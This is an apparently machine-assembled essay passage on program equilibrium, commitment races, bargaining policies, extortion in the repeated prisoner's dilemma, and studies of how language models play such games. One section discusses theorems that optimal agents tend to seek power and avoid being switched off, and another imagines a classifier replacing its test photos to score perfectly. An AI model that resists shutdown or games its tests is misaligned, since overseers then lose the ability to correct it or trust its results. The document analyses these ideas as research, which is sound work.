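In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied players who each submit a computer program that plays for them and can read the other players' programs. Suppose Ann and Bob will play the prisoner's dilemma once, and both submit the same program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program defects, so he gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee had shown this in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

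This equilibrium is fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if someone from another community writes a slightly different version of the program, the two versions defect against each other.

One remedy is a program that looks for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two copies play each other, this seems circular, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves the circularity. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. The system can prove that if a short enough proof of this statement exists, both copies will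 find it and cooperate. By the theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both copies cooperate as long as the maximum length is large enough.

A more trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the cautious program defects against the trusting one, which cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves when they meet. The cautious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. By the same symmetry, two copies of the trusting program defect against each other, even though the program seems friendlier.

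*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that works like tit for tat in a game with a single round. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after about 20 steps on average, and both cooperate. A program that always defected would get an average payoff of only 1.2 against it. With three players, each program must simulate two others, so the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop.

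### More agreements than anyone needs

These programs make cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma stable, but it isn't the only stable outcome. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs. Some program equilibrium yields each combination of payoffs that the players could produce by choosing independently, at random or not, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it.

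In the demand game, an agent can always get 2 by claiming 2, and a rival who claims 8 can keep it from getting more. The game's three original equilibria are therefore program equilibria too. Programs also add a wasteful equilibrium in which both agents claim 2 and leave 6 unclaimed. Each agent submits a program that claims 2 against a copy of itself and 8 against anything else, so neither can get more than 2 by switching. The power to commit therefore makes the forecaster's problem worse in this game.

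Lopsided agreements are possible in the prisoner's dilemma too. In one, Bob's program always cooperates with Ann's, and hers cooperates half the time. She averages 4 and he averages 1.5, which is still better for him than mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that permanent defection also remains an equilibrium, regardless of how transparent the programs are to each other. They also show that if every player can change what its program does without the other noticing, every equilibrium without randomizing has the same outcome as one in the original game. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread.

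Agreement can be easier when agents have fewer commitments to choose from. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma who may each hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive otherwise. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative whatever the other spouse does, so neither has to guess the other's choice. But if the couple can choose from a rich enough set of commitments, the equilibria again include every feasible outcome that gives each spouse at least what they could secure alone.

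### Racing to commit

Agents don't always choose their programs at the same moment. Suppose Ann can bind herself to claim 8, and Bob learns of it before he claims anything. His best reply is to claim 2. Bob would like to do the same to her, so each wants to commit before the other does. The winner is the one whose commitment the other takes into account, who may not be the one who committed earlier. An agent that keeps thinking risks finding out that its rival has already committed, so it has a reason to bind itself early, before it has worked out which commitment is wise. Researchers call this a commitment race. If Ann and Bob both bind themselves to claim 8, each unaware of the other's commitment, both get nothing.

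Bob can protect himself by refusing to look, since a commitment he never learns about can't change his claim. But if Ann also refuses to look, they are back in the original demand game.

Parfit described a similar contest in 1984. If everyone can see that a person always carries out threats, that person could enslave people who always do what is best for themselves at the time. They can protect themselves by becoming people who just as visibly ignore threats, because then nobody gains by threatening them. In Parfit's story, the threatener forgets that the other person has changed and makes a threat out of habit, and both die.

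Agents who want only a fair share can still clash if they have different standards of fairness. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 10, but Bob has no use for more than 5. John Nash's bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 5 each. A rival solution by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gives each the same fraction of the most they could hope for. That maximum is 10 for Ann and 5 for Bob, so she gets 6⅔ and he gets 3⅓. If Ann has committed to rejecting anything less than her share under the second solution, and Bob to rejecting anything less than his under the first, their demands total 11⅔ and each thinks the other is being unfair.

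Agents that choose policies instead of acts still face the commitment race. Such an agent can avoid careless commitments, because it can still do whatever a wiser version of itself would have committed to. But DiGiovanni argues that it will also ignore information that would weaken its bargaining position, including the other agent's demand. Two such agents are then in effect making their demands simultaneously, and each may expect the other to give way.

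Repeated dealings can help. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, models two players who can each commit to a share at a small cost. In a single round, any player who commits in equilibrium demands the whole pie. If each deal becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, there are equilibria in which patient players both demand half almost every time, because accepting an unfair deal sets a precedent that hurts the player later. Pei proves that such equilibria exist but doesn't show that players will reach one.

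### How attempts to avoid a clash can fail

In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, two AI agents can commit themselves step by step, choose what to learn about each other, and delay decisions while they think. The model does not assume that they reach an equilibrium. DiGiovanni then asks why such agents would ever make incompatible demands if they can make any commitment believable and private information is not an obstacle. The essay considers three ways to avoid such demands, and the demand game can illustrate them.

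Bob could look at Ann's program before choosing his own. But people who look are probably planning to adapt to what they see, so Ann has a reason to write a program that claims 8 if Bob looked first. Doing so doesn't affect her payoff if he doesn't look. Bob then gets 2 for certain if he looks. If he commits to claiming 5 without looking, he gets 5 if Ann's program makes a compatible claim and nothing if it doesn't. So he should commit without looking if he thinks the chance of a compatible claim is above 40 percent.

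Bob could instead commit, without looking, to a program that claims 5 but drops to 2 if the claims would clash. Ann's program can read his, so she can have it claim 8 against any program that backs down. Bob again gets 2, so a program that doesn't back down may look better to him.

A more careful program would renegotiate only with an opponent that would have made the same claim anyway, so Ann could no longer gain by raising her claim to take advantage of it. Suppose that two such programs settle for 2 each, instead of nothing, whenever their claims clash. They would lose less in a clash, but this would also make bold claims less risky. Without the fallback, claiming 8 is better than claiming 5 only if the other agent is more than 1⅔ times as likely to claim 2 as to claim 5. With it, the other agent only has to be more likely to claim 2 than 5. DiGiovanni raises this problem for a related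 procedure. An agent that expects its rival to give way may refuse to take part, because taking part would encourage the rival to ask for more. The rival could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have done in a situation that never arose.

Ann and Bob may not need to look at each other if they think alike. If Ann is sure that Bob reasons exactly as she does, some decision theories let her treat her own choice as settling his, and both claim 5. Even a weak link might be enough. With the beliefs that earlier led both agents to claim 8, claiming 5 becomes better for Ann if she thinks there is a 6 percent chance that Bob will do whatever she does. But if she thinks he is otherwise 90 percent likely to claim 2, 5 percent likely to claim 5 and 5 percent likely to claim 8, that chance would have to be about one in three.

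DiGiovanni doubts that such links are reliable, because agents can share a decision theory without sharing an entire decision procedure. They may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different computational shortcuts. DiGiovanni suggests that rational agents will fall into several clusters, and that only members of the same cluster can predict each other accurately by examining their own reasoning.

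Agents who have watched each other for long enough may not need to be alike to predict each other. Kalai and Lehrer's players learned to predict each other this way. DiGiovanni answers that past behaviour is a poor guide to a bargain with much higher stakes, particularly if both agents have since changed how they reason about others. That is a good answer for a single high-stakes bargain, but a much weaker one for agents who strike similar bargains every week.

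DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict. Moderate demands are safer because they are compatible with more of the demands others might make. The argument shows only that cleverness and the ability to commit don't guarantee compatible demands.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Some people think the following policy removes the reason to race. Suppose Ann proposes how to split 10, and Bob thinks 5 each is fair. If she proposes to keep 6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. She then averages slightly less than 5, so she gains nothing by asking for more than half. Bob still gets something most of the time, unlike someone who refuses every unfair offer.

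| Ann keeps | Bob accepts with a probability just below | Bob averages about |
|---|---|---|
| **6** | 83% | 3.3 |
| **7** | 71% | 2.1 |
| **8** | 63% | 1.3 |
| **9** | 56% | 0.6 |

Whether the policy pays depends on who makes the offers. Suppose the only possible offers are 5 and 4. Some proposers respond to policies, so they offer 5 to Bob but 4 to anyone who always accepts. A share *f* of proposers are fixed on offering 4 to everybody. Someone who always accepts then gets 4 every time. Bob averages

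5(1 − *f*) + 3.33*f*.

This is more than 4 if *f* is below about 60 percent. Refusing every offer of 4 would be worthwhile only if *f* were below 20 percent, so refusing occasionally is considerably better.

The policy also calls for a smaller chance of retaliation when a war would be more disastrous for the other agent. In the island game, Ann needed a 3/8 chance of retaliation to deter Bob. If a war would leave him with −100 instead of 0, a 3 percent chance would be enough. To calculate that chance, Ann has to know how bad a war would be for Bob.

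Defenders reply that no one has a reason to become a fixed proposer. Bob's chance of accepting depends only on the offer, not on how it came about, so Ann can't profit by committing before he does or by sending a representative who has no authority to bargain. If she could, Bob would be encouraging people to become fixed proposers.

This reply assumes that Ann chooses her offer with Bob's policy in mind. If she can't tell which responders follow it, keeping 6 is better than offering 5 even if only a few people always accept, because she earns 6 from those people and almost 5 on average from the policy's followers. If a fifth of responders always accept, the rest would have to accept less than 79 percent of the time for offering 5 to earn her more.

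DiGiovanni, who calls a version of this proposal the Fair Policy, argues that it solves the whole problem only if virtually all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt it, or if the other side chooses its policy as a best reply to yours. Bob can't be confident that Ann will choose her policy as a reply to his, since he is deliberately not choosing his as a reply to hers, to keep her from exploiting him. She might even refuse to deal with people whose idea of fairness differs from hers, in the hope that they will change it.

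The policy limits the damage from honest disagreement about what is fair. If Ann asks for 6⅔ because she thinks that is fair, and Bob thinks 5 is fair, he accepts almost three quarters of the time. If both agents always rejected offers they considered unfair, they would fail to agree every time. But failing slightly more than a quarter of the time is still terrible if failure means war.

### Tournaments of clever policies

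In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), he received 14 entries and played them against each other in games of 200 rounds. The winner was tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 entries, and tit for tat won again. The entrants were clever designers who had all read about its first win, and the rules let them submit any program, including someone else's. Even so, only Rapoport entered tit for tat, and the others chose different policies.

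Tit for tat can't score more than its opponent in any single game, because it never defects more often than the opponent has. It won by doing fairly well against many kinds of opponent, so its success depended on the other entries. Over 200 rounds with Ann and Bob's payoffs, a permanent defector earns 1,000 against an unconditional cooperator, while tit for tat earns 600. Against a tit-for-tat player, the defector earns 204 and tit for tat again earns 600. In a field of only these three policies, permanent defection scores higher than tit for tat if there are at least as many unconditional cooperators as tit-for-tat players.

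Later work confirms that the result was not general, and after four decades the best policy still depends on who else is playing. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015; a different Rapoport) reanalysed data from the first tournament and found that tit for tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the payoffs. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* ran a tournament of 176 policies 50,000 times, and tit for tat never won. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 policies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across diverse conditions.

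### Extortion

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered extortionate policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which seem well suited to a clever bully. Such a policy guarantees that its user does at least as well as the opponent, and it rewards the opponent for cooperating. The following example defects in the first round and then bases each move on the previous round. Its rules come from an experiment described in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*.

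| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 69% |
| **Only the extortioner cooperated** | 0% |
| **Only the opponent cooperated** | 54% |
| **Both defected** | 0% |

These probabilities fix a relationship between the two players' long-run averages. With Ann and Bob's payoffs, if *x* is the extortioner's average and *y* is the opponent's, then

*x* − 1 = 3(*y* − 1).

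The extortioner gains three times as much above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 as the opponent does. If the opponent always cooperates, the opponent averages 1.91 and the extortioner averages 3.73. An opponent who always defects gets 1, so a selfish opponent should always cooperate.

Extortion works much less well once it is common. When two extortioners meet, each is supposed to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything, so both defect throughout and get 1. A lone unconditional cooperator among them would do better, averaging 1.91. In a 2013 study of evolving populations, Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that extortion can help cooperation get started but is not a stable outcome in reasonably large populations. Extortion did better when two separate populations evolved against each other, and it favoured the one that changed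 more slowly, just as a commitment race favours the side that doesn't adapt.

People resist extortion even when giving in would pay. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), students played 60 rounds against either an extortionate or a generous program, without being told what kind of opponent they faced. The payoffs had the same proportions as Ann and Bob's, with 30 cents each for mutual cooperation. The extortionate programs outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs, because people punished them by refusing to cooperate fully. Under the equation above, each cent a student gave up this way cost the extortioner three. These refusals resemble the rejection of low offers in the ultimatum game, and a forecaster who assumed that people care only about money would have recommended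 the wrong program.

The result depends on the circumstances. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) report an experiment with the opposite result in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. This counts in favour of equilibrium analysis, which identified where extortion could last.

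Rewards and power can also keep extortion going. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) paid a bonus to whichever player finished ahead. Extortioners then resisted their partners' attempts to discipline them, and the partners had to give in. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 players who had more power than their partners used it to extort. They averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for powerful players who did not extort. Their partners averaged 16.1 cents, and would have got 22.1 from a player who didn't extort them.

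## Do AI systems play the way theory calls rational?

The entrants in Axelrod's tournaments wrote their programs by hand, so anyone could read the rules the programs followed. Today's AI systems get their policies from training, in which an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers to raise a score, and developers can't tell what a system will do just by reading those numbers. A forecaster could still rely on theory if systems became more rational as they became more capable.

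Krueger (2019) named this idea in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, but doubted it. One argument for it is that agents that examine themselves tend to lose their irrational habits. A reader commenting on the post imagined an agent built to be certain that 51 is prime. If it designs a successor, it has no reason to build in that belief, because it expects any competent reasoner to work out such a fact alone. The successor then finds that 51 is 3 × 17. Another argument is that the simplest policy training can produce for a complicated enough task may be one that plans towards goals.

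Krueger replies that rationality looks more like a design choice. For example, a program that learns to label photographs might be scored on accuracy. If it were a rational maximizer of accuracy and had the opportunity, it would try to replace the test photographs with easy ones to score 100 percent. In Krueger's experience, ordinary training doesn't produce programs that do this, even when they have the opportunity. Krueger suspects that how rational an agent is at the start limits how rational it can make itself.

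Rohin Shah, another commenter, expects advanced systems to pursue goals for the more mundane reason that people want things done and will build systems to do them. This argument seems stronger. But a system can pursue a goal competently and still face a game with several equilibria, or have goals that the forecaster left out of the payoffs.

### Optimal policies and trained ones

Many theorems about rational agents describe optimal policies, which earn the highest possible expected reward. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves a well-known theorem of this kind, defining power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

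Suppose a robot can switch itself off or enter a room that leads to three other final states. If each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, entering the room is optimal with probability 3/4. The theorem generalizes this kind of symmetry to show that, in many environments where an agent can be shut down, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

The theorem is based on counting reward functions, but developers don't pick them at random. It also doesn't establish whether training finds an optimal policy, and the paper left that extension to later work. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the thesis of its lead author, Alexander Turner, addresses this problem. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that a decision procedure can have the tendency without being optimal, as long as changing a parameter can redirect it to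 many different goals. For example, suppose the robot reaches its favourite final state only 70 percent of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the others at random. When its favourite is beyond the room, it still enters the room 90 percent of the time.

Training may not produce anything that can be redirected so neatly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Turner's own warning that trained policies do not optimize reward. A robot rewarded for fetching coffee may have learned only habits that usually end with coffee, so we can't deduce from the reward what it will do near an off switch.

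*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that agents will seek power, but argues that it may not predict much except where they could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. This exception makes sense because, for many goals, a little extra power may not be worth the effort of getting it, while absolute power would help with almost any goal.

### Twenty-five models and thirty-eight games

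*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) reports how 25 language models from seven developers played 38 games, making 826,990 decisions in 51,906 trials. Each prompt described the payoffs in words, gave the moves neutral labels such as J and F, and listed everything that had happened so far. Most games lasted ten rounds, which the prompt specified.

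Cooperation varied far more across the models than coordination or strategic depth did. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models coordinated successfully between 62 and 85 percent of the time, and their scores for strategic depth, from games such as guessing two thirds of the average, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as Ann and Bob's. The last three columns of the table below also include other cooperation games.

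| | Cooperation rate | In the last round | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5% | 57% | 93% | 4.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56% | 0% | 77.5% | 3% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | under 3% | 2% | 1% |

Backward induction leads to defection in all ten rounds, so GPT-5 Nano's behaviour is closest to the theory. But as in the centipede game, following the equilibrium is a poor policy against opponents who don't follow it. Against tit for tat, one of the opponents, permanent defection earns 14 over ten rounds, permanent cooperation 30, and cooperating until a defection in the last round 32. Gemini 3 Pro's average behaviour resembles the last of these strategies. It cooperated in 87 percent of first rounds and more than half the time up to round 9, then never in round 10.

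Last-round cooperation is harder to explain, because the other player can no longer reciprocate. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation in itself, and notes that they mention fairness in their written reasoning even in round 10. If so, the points were not their real payoffs, just as the dollars were not Dennett's in Hofstadter's experiment. Affonso concedes that the models may instead not be inclined to apply backward induction. Repeating the game with a much larger reward for a final defection would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that values cooperation a fixed amount should defect once the reward is large enough.

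The 57 percent figure also depends on how the opponents played. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and almost never with an opponent that had just defected, so much of the later decline may be retaliation. But Gemini 3 Pro faced the same opponents, so they can't explain the difference between the two models.

### What made the models different?

The company that developed a model was a better predictor of the model's cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Anthropic's four most capable models in the study cooperated between 69 and 71.5 percent of the time. In a series of OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. In Google's, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso attributes these differences to how the companies train their models.

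That is plausible, but the study can't establish it, because Affonso didn't train any models and developers differ in data, methods and much else. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, so knowing that OpenAI made a model would have been a poor basis for forecasting whether it would cooperate.

The models also didn't all face the same opponents. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper ones, played both each other and fixed strategies. The nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. Anthropic's cheaper models cooperated about 30 points less than its frontier models, and part of that gap could come from the difference in opponents. That difference is less likely to explain the contrast between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6, which was already present in the first round, before any opponent had moved.

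To identify a cause, researchers have to change the training and hold the rest constant. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, February 2026) did this with small neural networks that learned to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Networks that trained only with another learner ended up defecting, while those that spent half their games with other learners and half with a wide variety of simple fixed policies ended up cooperating.

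The networks cooperated because they had to adapt to varied opponents. To do well, a network had to work out during a game whom it was facing and adjust its play, which left it open to extortion. When two networks that had learned to extort trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, until both did. When the researchers told the networks at the start who their opponent was, the networks no longer needed to adapt and went back to defecting.

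These networks are far simpler than language models, so the experiment doesn't explain Affonso's numbers. But it shows that the same learning method, payoffs and game can lead to opposite policies, depending on who the learner practised with.

### Breaking even with a perfect player

Equilibrium gives a more precise prediction in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, and the newest models do well by that standard. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used computer-generated betting games resembling small versions of poker, so that no model could have memorized the solutions. The study calculated exact equilibria for 27 of the games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategies. Five frontier models roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips a deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. GPT-6 Astra, added to the study in September 2026, chose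 an action as good as any available against the equilibrium player in 99.1 percent of its decisions.

But the models did not play the equilibrium. Equilibrium in such games usually requires randomizing, and the strongest models nearly always gave the same answer in the same situation. They could still break even against an equilibrium player, because such a player makes all the moves in the opponent's equilibrium mixture equally good. In the coin game, if Colin tosses his coin, Rowena breaks even by always showing heads, but she loses every round once he notices.

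No player in the study could detect this, since each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier ones. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent exploiting the top models' predictability would gain only about 0.06 chips a deal. But this estimate assumes that each model otherwise plays the equilibrium, and the hardest games were mostly too large to solve. A forecaster can use the equilibrium to predict how much these models win, at least in games of this size, but not how often they bluff.

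Smaller models may be recalling textbook answers. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (May 2026), Nie, Luo and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that did well on famous games, on unnamed games with random payoffs. They counted a success if the best of four answers was close to equilibrium. The model succeeded on 34 percent of games with two moves per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five. Training it on solved games with two or three moves raised the five-move figure to 61 percent, so the model could learn to calculate approximate equilibria.

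Even models that calculate well often have trouble predicting what the other player will do. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, August 2026) tested four models on games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different move. When the prompt stated the opponent's level, the models reasoned accurately up to ten levels deep, far deeper than people usually go. When they had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves, their accuracy fell sharply. Most errors came from taking the wrong number of reasoning steps, not from miscalculating a best reply.

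*GENSTRAT* reports a similar result from five games where the researchers could calculate the best reply to a particular program. GPT-5.4's replies were almost perfect when it could read the program, but when it couldn't, they scored only 81 percent on a scale from the worst reply (0) to the best (100). For these models, as for the chess players in the centipede game, knowing how well an agent can reason doesn't tell us what it will expect its opponent to do.

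### Rewording the same game

A model's measured policy may also depend on how researchers describe the game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, rechecked their own experiment from February 2026, in which seven models played 1,855 games. In one game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described this game in three ways without changing the payoffs. With low numbers, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8 percent of the time under the original description and 65 to 67 percent under the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59 percent of the time under all three.

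Under the standard theory, all the descriptions are of the same game, with the same equilibria. The experiment doesn't show what made the difference, because only the original description used the word "bluff", while the new ones repeated the range of legal claims in every round. A forecast based on GPT-4o-mini's behaviour with one description would still have been badly wrong about the others.

The audit also found that the software had filled in some of the recorded moves because models had returned no answer. The researchers had limited the length of each response, and some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, the software filled in a defection for 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. In an auction, it entered the equilibrium bid, so a model that hadn't answered appeared to bid perfectly. With the invalid moves removed, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma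 stayed at about 90 percent through round 15, whereas the original data had shown it declining.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun then compared ways of predicting bluffs they had left out of their estimates. Simply assuming that each model would keep bluffing at its past rate predicted these bluffs at least as well as every version of Nash or quantal response equilibrium they tried. This suggests that for a known model in a familiar prompt, a forecaster should start from the model's past behavior.

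### Would repeated play lead them to equilibrium?

A single game may be too hard a test, since agents that play each other repeatedly can learn. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) adapts Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to language models. The theorem's players always choose a best reply to their beliefs, but language models choose partly at random. Kang therefore assumes that an agent picks one hypothesis about its opponent, with a probability equal to its confidence in it, and replies as if that hypothesis were true.

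In the demand game, suppose an agent is 60 percent sure that the other player always claims 2, 30 percent sure that it always claims 5 and 10 percent sure that it always claims 8. With these beliefs, a player who maximizes expected payoff always claims 8. Kang's agent claims 8 with probability 0.6, 5 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.1. Once a round or two has shown which hypothesis is right, Kang's agent makes the same claims as the maximizer.

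Kang calls agents "reasonably reasoning" if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and their replies become nearly optimal as they learn. Under the theorem, such agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. Like Kalai and Lehrer's players, they need a grain of truth in their beliefs. The theorem excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, where learning and optimizing can conflict.

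The theorem is an advance on assuming perfect maximizers, but its conclusion is a weak forecast because the folk theorem still applies: the equilibrium could be lasting cooperation, permanent defection or an outcome that favors one player. The theorem also covers language models only if they meet its conditions. Kang cites evidence that they learn from text in roughly the way Bayes' rule requires, and tested Qwen 3.5-27B against itself in five repeated games. As the theory predicts, a version that only forecast the opponent's next move could reach the equilibrium of a single round, while a version that compared long-term plans could sustain cooperation. But Kang imposed these decision procedures on the model, so the experiment shows much less about how it plays without them.

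### When the opponent is a copy

Nash equilibrium assumes that each player can change its policy while the others keep theirs. This is doubtful for AI systems, because the same model may be playing on both sides. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own moves along with everything else in the world. Such an agent follows evidential decision theory and treats its own choice as evidence about similar agents, so it cooperates with an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma.

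Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium as a set of policies in which each agent does as well as it can, given how similar the agents really are. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each does as well as it can given what it believes about the similarity. They prove that their agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth. They also describe idealized agents that have such beliefs, though no real computer could run them. These agents consider every universe a computer could simulate and favour the simpler ones. They expect some similarity from the start, because a universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

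*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler version that uses a number *b*, the probability that the other player will follow if you change your policy. Suppose Ann and Bob both cooperate, and Ann considers defecting with a small probability. Per unit of that probability, she gains 2 points from her own defection and loses 3*b* from Bob's matching defections, so cooperation is stable if *b* is at least 2/3. If both defect and Ann considers cooperating with a small probability, she loses 1 point per unit of probability and gains 4*b* from Bob's response, so defection is stable only if *b* is at most 1/4. When *b* is between 1/4 and 2/3, the stable policy is to randomize. When *b* is 0, the theory gives the Nash equilibrium, and when *b* is 1, it gives whichever shared policy is best for both.

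In a study published in August 2026, Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. When similarity wasn't mentioned, eight of the nine defected essentially every time in a single prisoner's dilemma, and only the oldest, GPT-4o, often cooperated. The models differed in how they responded as the similarity score rose.

| | Response to a higher similarity score |
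|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B** | Always defected at 0%, and always cooperated from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | Defected at every score, including 100% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then fell back to 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixed both moves throughout, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |

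Each figure comes from only ten answers, but the contrasts at a score of 100 percent are too large to be chance. They match the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini treated the other player's move as something it couldn't affect, as causal decision theory does. Several others treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same move. They seldom mentioned the welfare of both players and usually presented cooperation as the way to get the most for themselves. Two models given the same facts can therefore both aim to maximize their own payoff and still make opposite moves. Claude Haiku 4.5's pattern is harder to defend, since neither theory recommends cooperating with a fairly similar player and defecting against an identical one.

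More capable models may be converging on one side of this dispute. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues reported that more capable models were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues quote, again found that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory. These correlations give some support to convergent rationality, but they don't establish whether the change comes from better reasoning or from developers' training material. The trend across models is also a poor guide to any one model, as GPT-5.4 mini illustrates.

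Some models also cooperated without any real information about how similar the players were. Gemini and Claude cooperated in response to similarity scores that Kundu and colleagues had based on random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.
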